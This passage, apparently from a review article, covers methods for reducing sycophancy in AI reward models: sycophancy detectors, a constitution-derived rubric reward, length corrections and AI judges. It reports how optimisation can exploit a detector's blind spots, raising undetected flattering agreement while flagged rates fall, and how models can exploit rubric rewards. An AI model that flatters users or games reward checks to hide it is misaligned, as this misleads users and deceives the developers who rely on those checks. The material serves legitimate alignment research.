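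Stronger optimisation can exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose the base policy agrees 20% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of those answers but misses the 10% that agree only through selective framing. A penalty of 0.3 reduces agreement to 15% at β = 10, but at β = 20 agreement rises to 39% because training has made the undetected answers much more common. The detector would flag less than 1% of all answers at that point, so a developer who relied on it would think the problem had almost disappeared. Shapira and colleagues raise the same concern because a model can endorse a belief implicitly and neutral answers are hard to tell from mild support.

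### A reward built from a written constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, split the whole reward into criteria that a developer can inspect and change. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and a source passage. Some items describe good behaviour, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and others describe bad behaviour, such as overstating certainty.

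Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are separate grading items. Because praise may be deserved, a grader tests for sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, getting a fresh answer from the same model, and checking whether the substance of the judgement has changed. Another item covers "performative independence", in which a model moves away from the user's view.

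The experiments used 89 of the items with three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of answers on the items. It then read the full constitution and ranked the same answers from best to worst. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a reward to those rankings, as a weighted sum of the item scores:

r(answer) = w₁ × item₁ + w₂ × item₂ + … + w₈₉ × item₈₉.

They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It assumes that the probability of picking an answer first is proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, and that each later pick follows the same rule among the remaining answers.

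The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. So a reward fitted to a rater's choices can favour sycophancy even when the rater's written instructions discourage it. Each weight was estimated with the other 88 items held constant and from only about 800 rankings, so the result doesn't show that Gemma preferred sycophantic answers overall. The developers of an ordinary reward model, though, would have no separate sycophancy weight to check.

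Gaebler and colleagues then added penalties of different sizes for both sycophancy and performative independence. For each prompt, they chose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool and trained the model to imitate it. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text from 1 to 5 twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it.

Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. Under the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in the other open and commercial models tested, though it didn't disappear. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to grading errors. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed about the same. On a test of following instructions, Gemma generally scored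 above its original level and the other two models below theirs, but larger penalties didn't consistently lower the scores.

They also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine how much each item matters, but they can no longer directly reward sycophancy. The results were similar. A sign constraint is weaker than a penalty because it allows a weight of zero, and sycophantic answers can still gain reward through other items that tend to accompany agreement.

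In another experiment, the researchers deliberately biased preference labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the models trained with them, while the rubric rewards passed on little. The rubric records whether a person's gender changed the recommendation but not which gender benefited, so the fitted reward could not directly learn the stereotype. A developer can therefore limit a bias by controlling what the reward can depend on.

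People could help set such weights by explaining their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed participants a model's guesses about why they had made each choice and let them correct the guesses. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, the corrections helped the model predict later choices. A rater of chatbot answers could use the same method to say that they chose an answer because it was clear, not because it agreed with the user. But chatbot answers may be harder to describe this way, since the method's named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

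### Separating length and style from content

Most earlier corrections target one bias at a time. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model to give two scores, one that follows the answer's length and one that is uncorrelated with it. The developer then optimises against only the second. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) instead correct a finished reward model by estimating how its reward changes with length and subtracting that effect. Their method is easier to apply to an existing model, but with either method the developer has to decide how much of the reward for length is undeserved.

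Like style control on Chatbot Arena, a length correction can remove too much. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and 70% of correct answers are long compared with 30% of wrong ones. Scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 is perfectly accurate, but the scores correlate with length. Removing that correlation means subtracting 0.4 from every long answer's score. A long correct answer then scores 0.6 and a short correct one scores 1, even if the user needed the extra detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by adding training pairs that differ in one feature, but someone has to decide which version in each pair is better.

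Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In the earlier best-of-8 example, agreement rises only from 20% to about 24% if the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1. If half of that spread came from length and a correction removed it, agreement would instead rise to about 28%, because the same lead of 0.16 would more often determine which answer wins. Lamparth and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution". It is one reason Gaebler and colleagues wanted a rubric that covers a broad range of behaviour, although optimization could still shift to anything the rubric omits.

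### AI judges in place of raters

Most of these methods rely on language models to check claims, detect agreement or score items. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, since that could avoid human raters' biases. The evidence so far is mixed. For example, the chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as raters chose flattering answers more often than people did.

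Papadatos and Freedman found that selecting answers with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the probe. They suggest this may be because no humans rated the answers, though the AI that generated the preferences was itself sycophantic in other tests. They also suggest that the model may have been too small to learn the bias.

Human explanations can make AI judges more reliable. Wang and colleagues used 49 examples to test ways of deciding whether a reward model's critique was sound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critiques directly, it was right 73% of the time. When it compared their main points with a person's critique of the same answers, it was right 92% of the time. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

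Judges trained with these comparisons as part of the reward also did better than judges trained on the choices alone. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for a sound critique if the judge picked the wrong answer. They also trained a second model to predict the critique scores where no human critique existed, and kept updating it as the judge changed. But the standard was still human opinion, so the judge would learn any mistakes in the human critiques.

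Gaebler and colleagues cite work showing that models can also exploit rubric rewards under optimisation. Their own models learned from fixed pools of answers, so training never searched for new answers that would fool the graders, as reinforcement learning would.

### Keeping tone and tact

Preferences capture things that a correctness check misses. Wen and colleagues trained a model only on correctness, and people often found the explanations for its right answers unconvincing. Users may also be more willing to accept a correction if it is tactful. Preference training can improve accuracy too. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF and DPO reduced false statements, including common misconceptions.

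A developer can keep both by checking correctness first and using the preference reward only to choose among the answers that pass. Suppose the developer draws eight answers about the Great Wall, and the check passes every correction and 5% of agreeing answers. The preference reward would choose any agreeing answer that passed, but the user would see one only 1 − 0.99⁸ = 8% of the time, compared with 83% without the check. With 64 draws, the 8% would rise to 47%, so the check has to become more accurate as optimisation pressure increases.

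Many requests, such as feedback on a poem or advice about a quarrel, have no correct answer to check against. Gaebler and colleagues' comparison still works for these, because it tests only whether the model's judgement changes with the user's opinion. A model could pass by giving every user the same bad advice, so someone still has to decide what good advice is.
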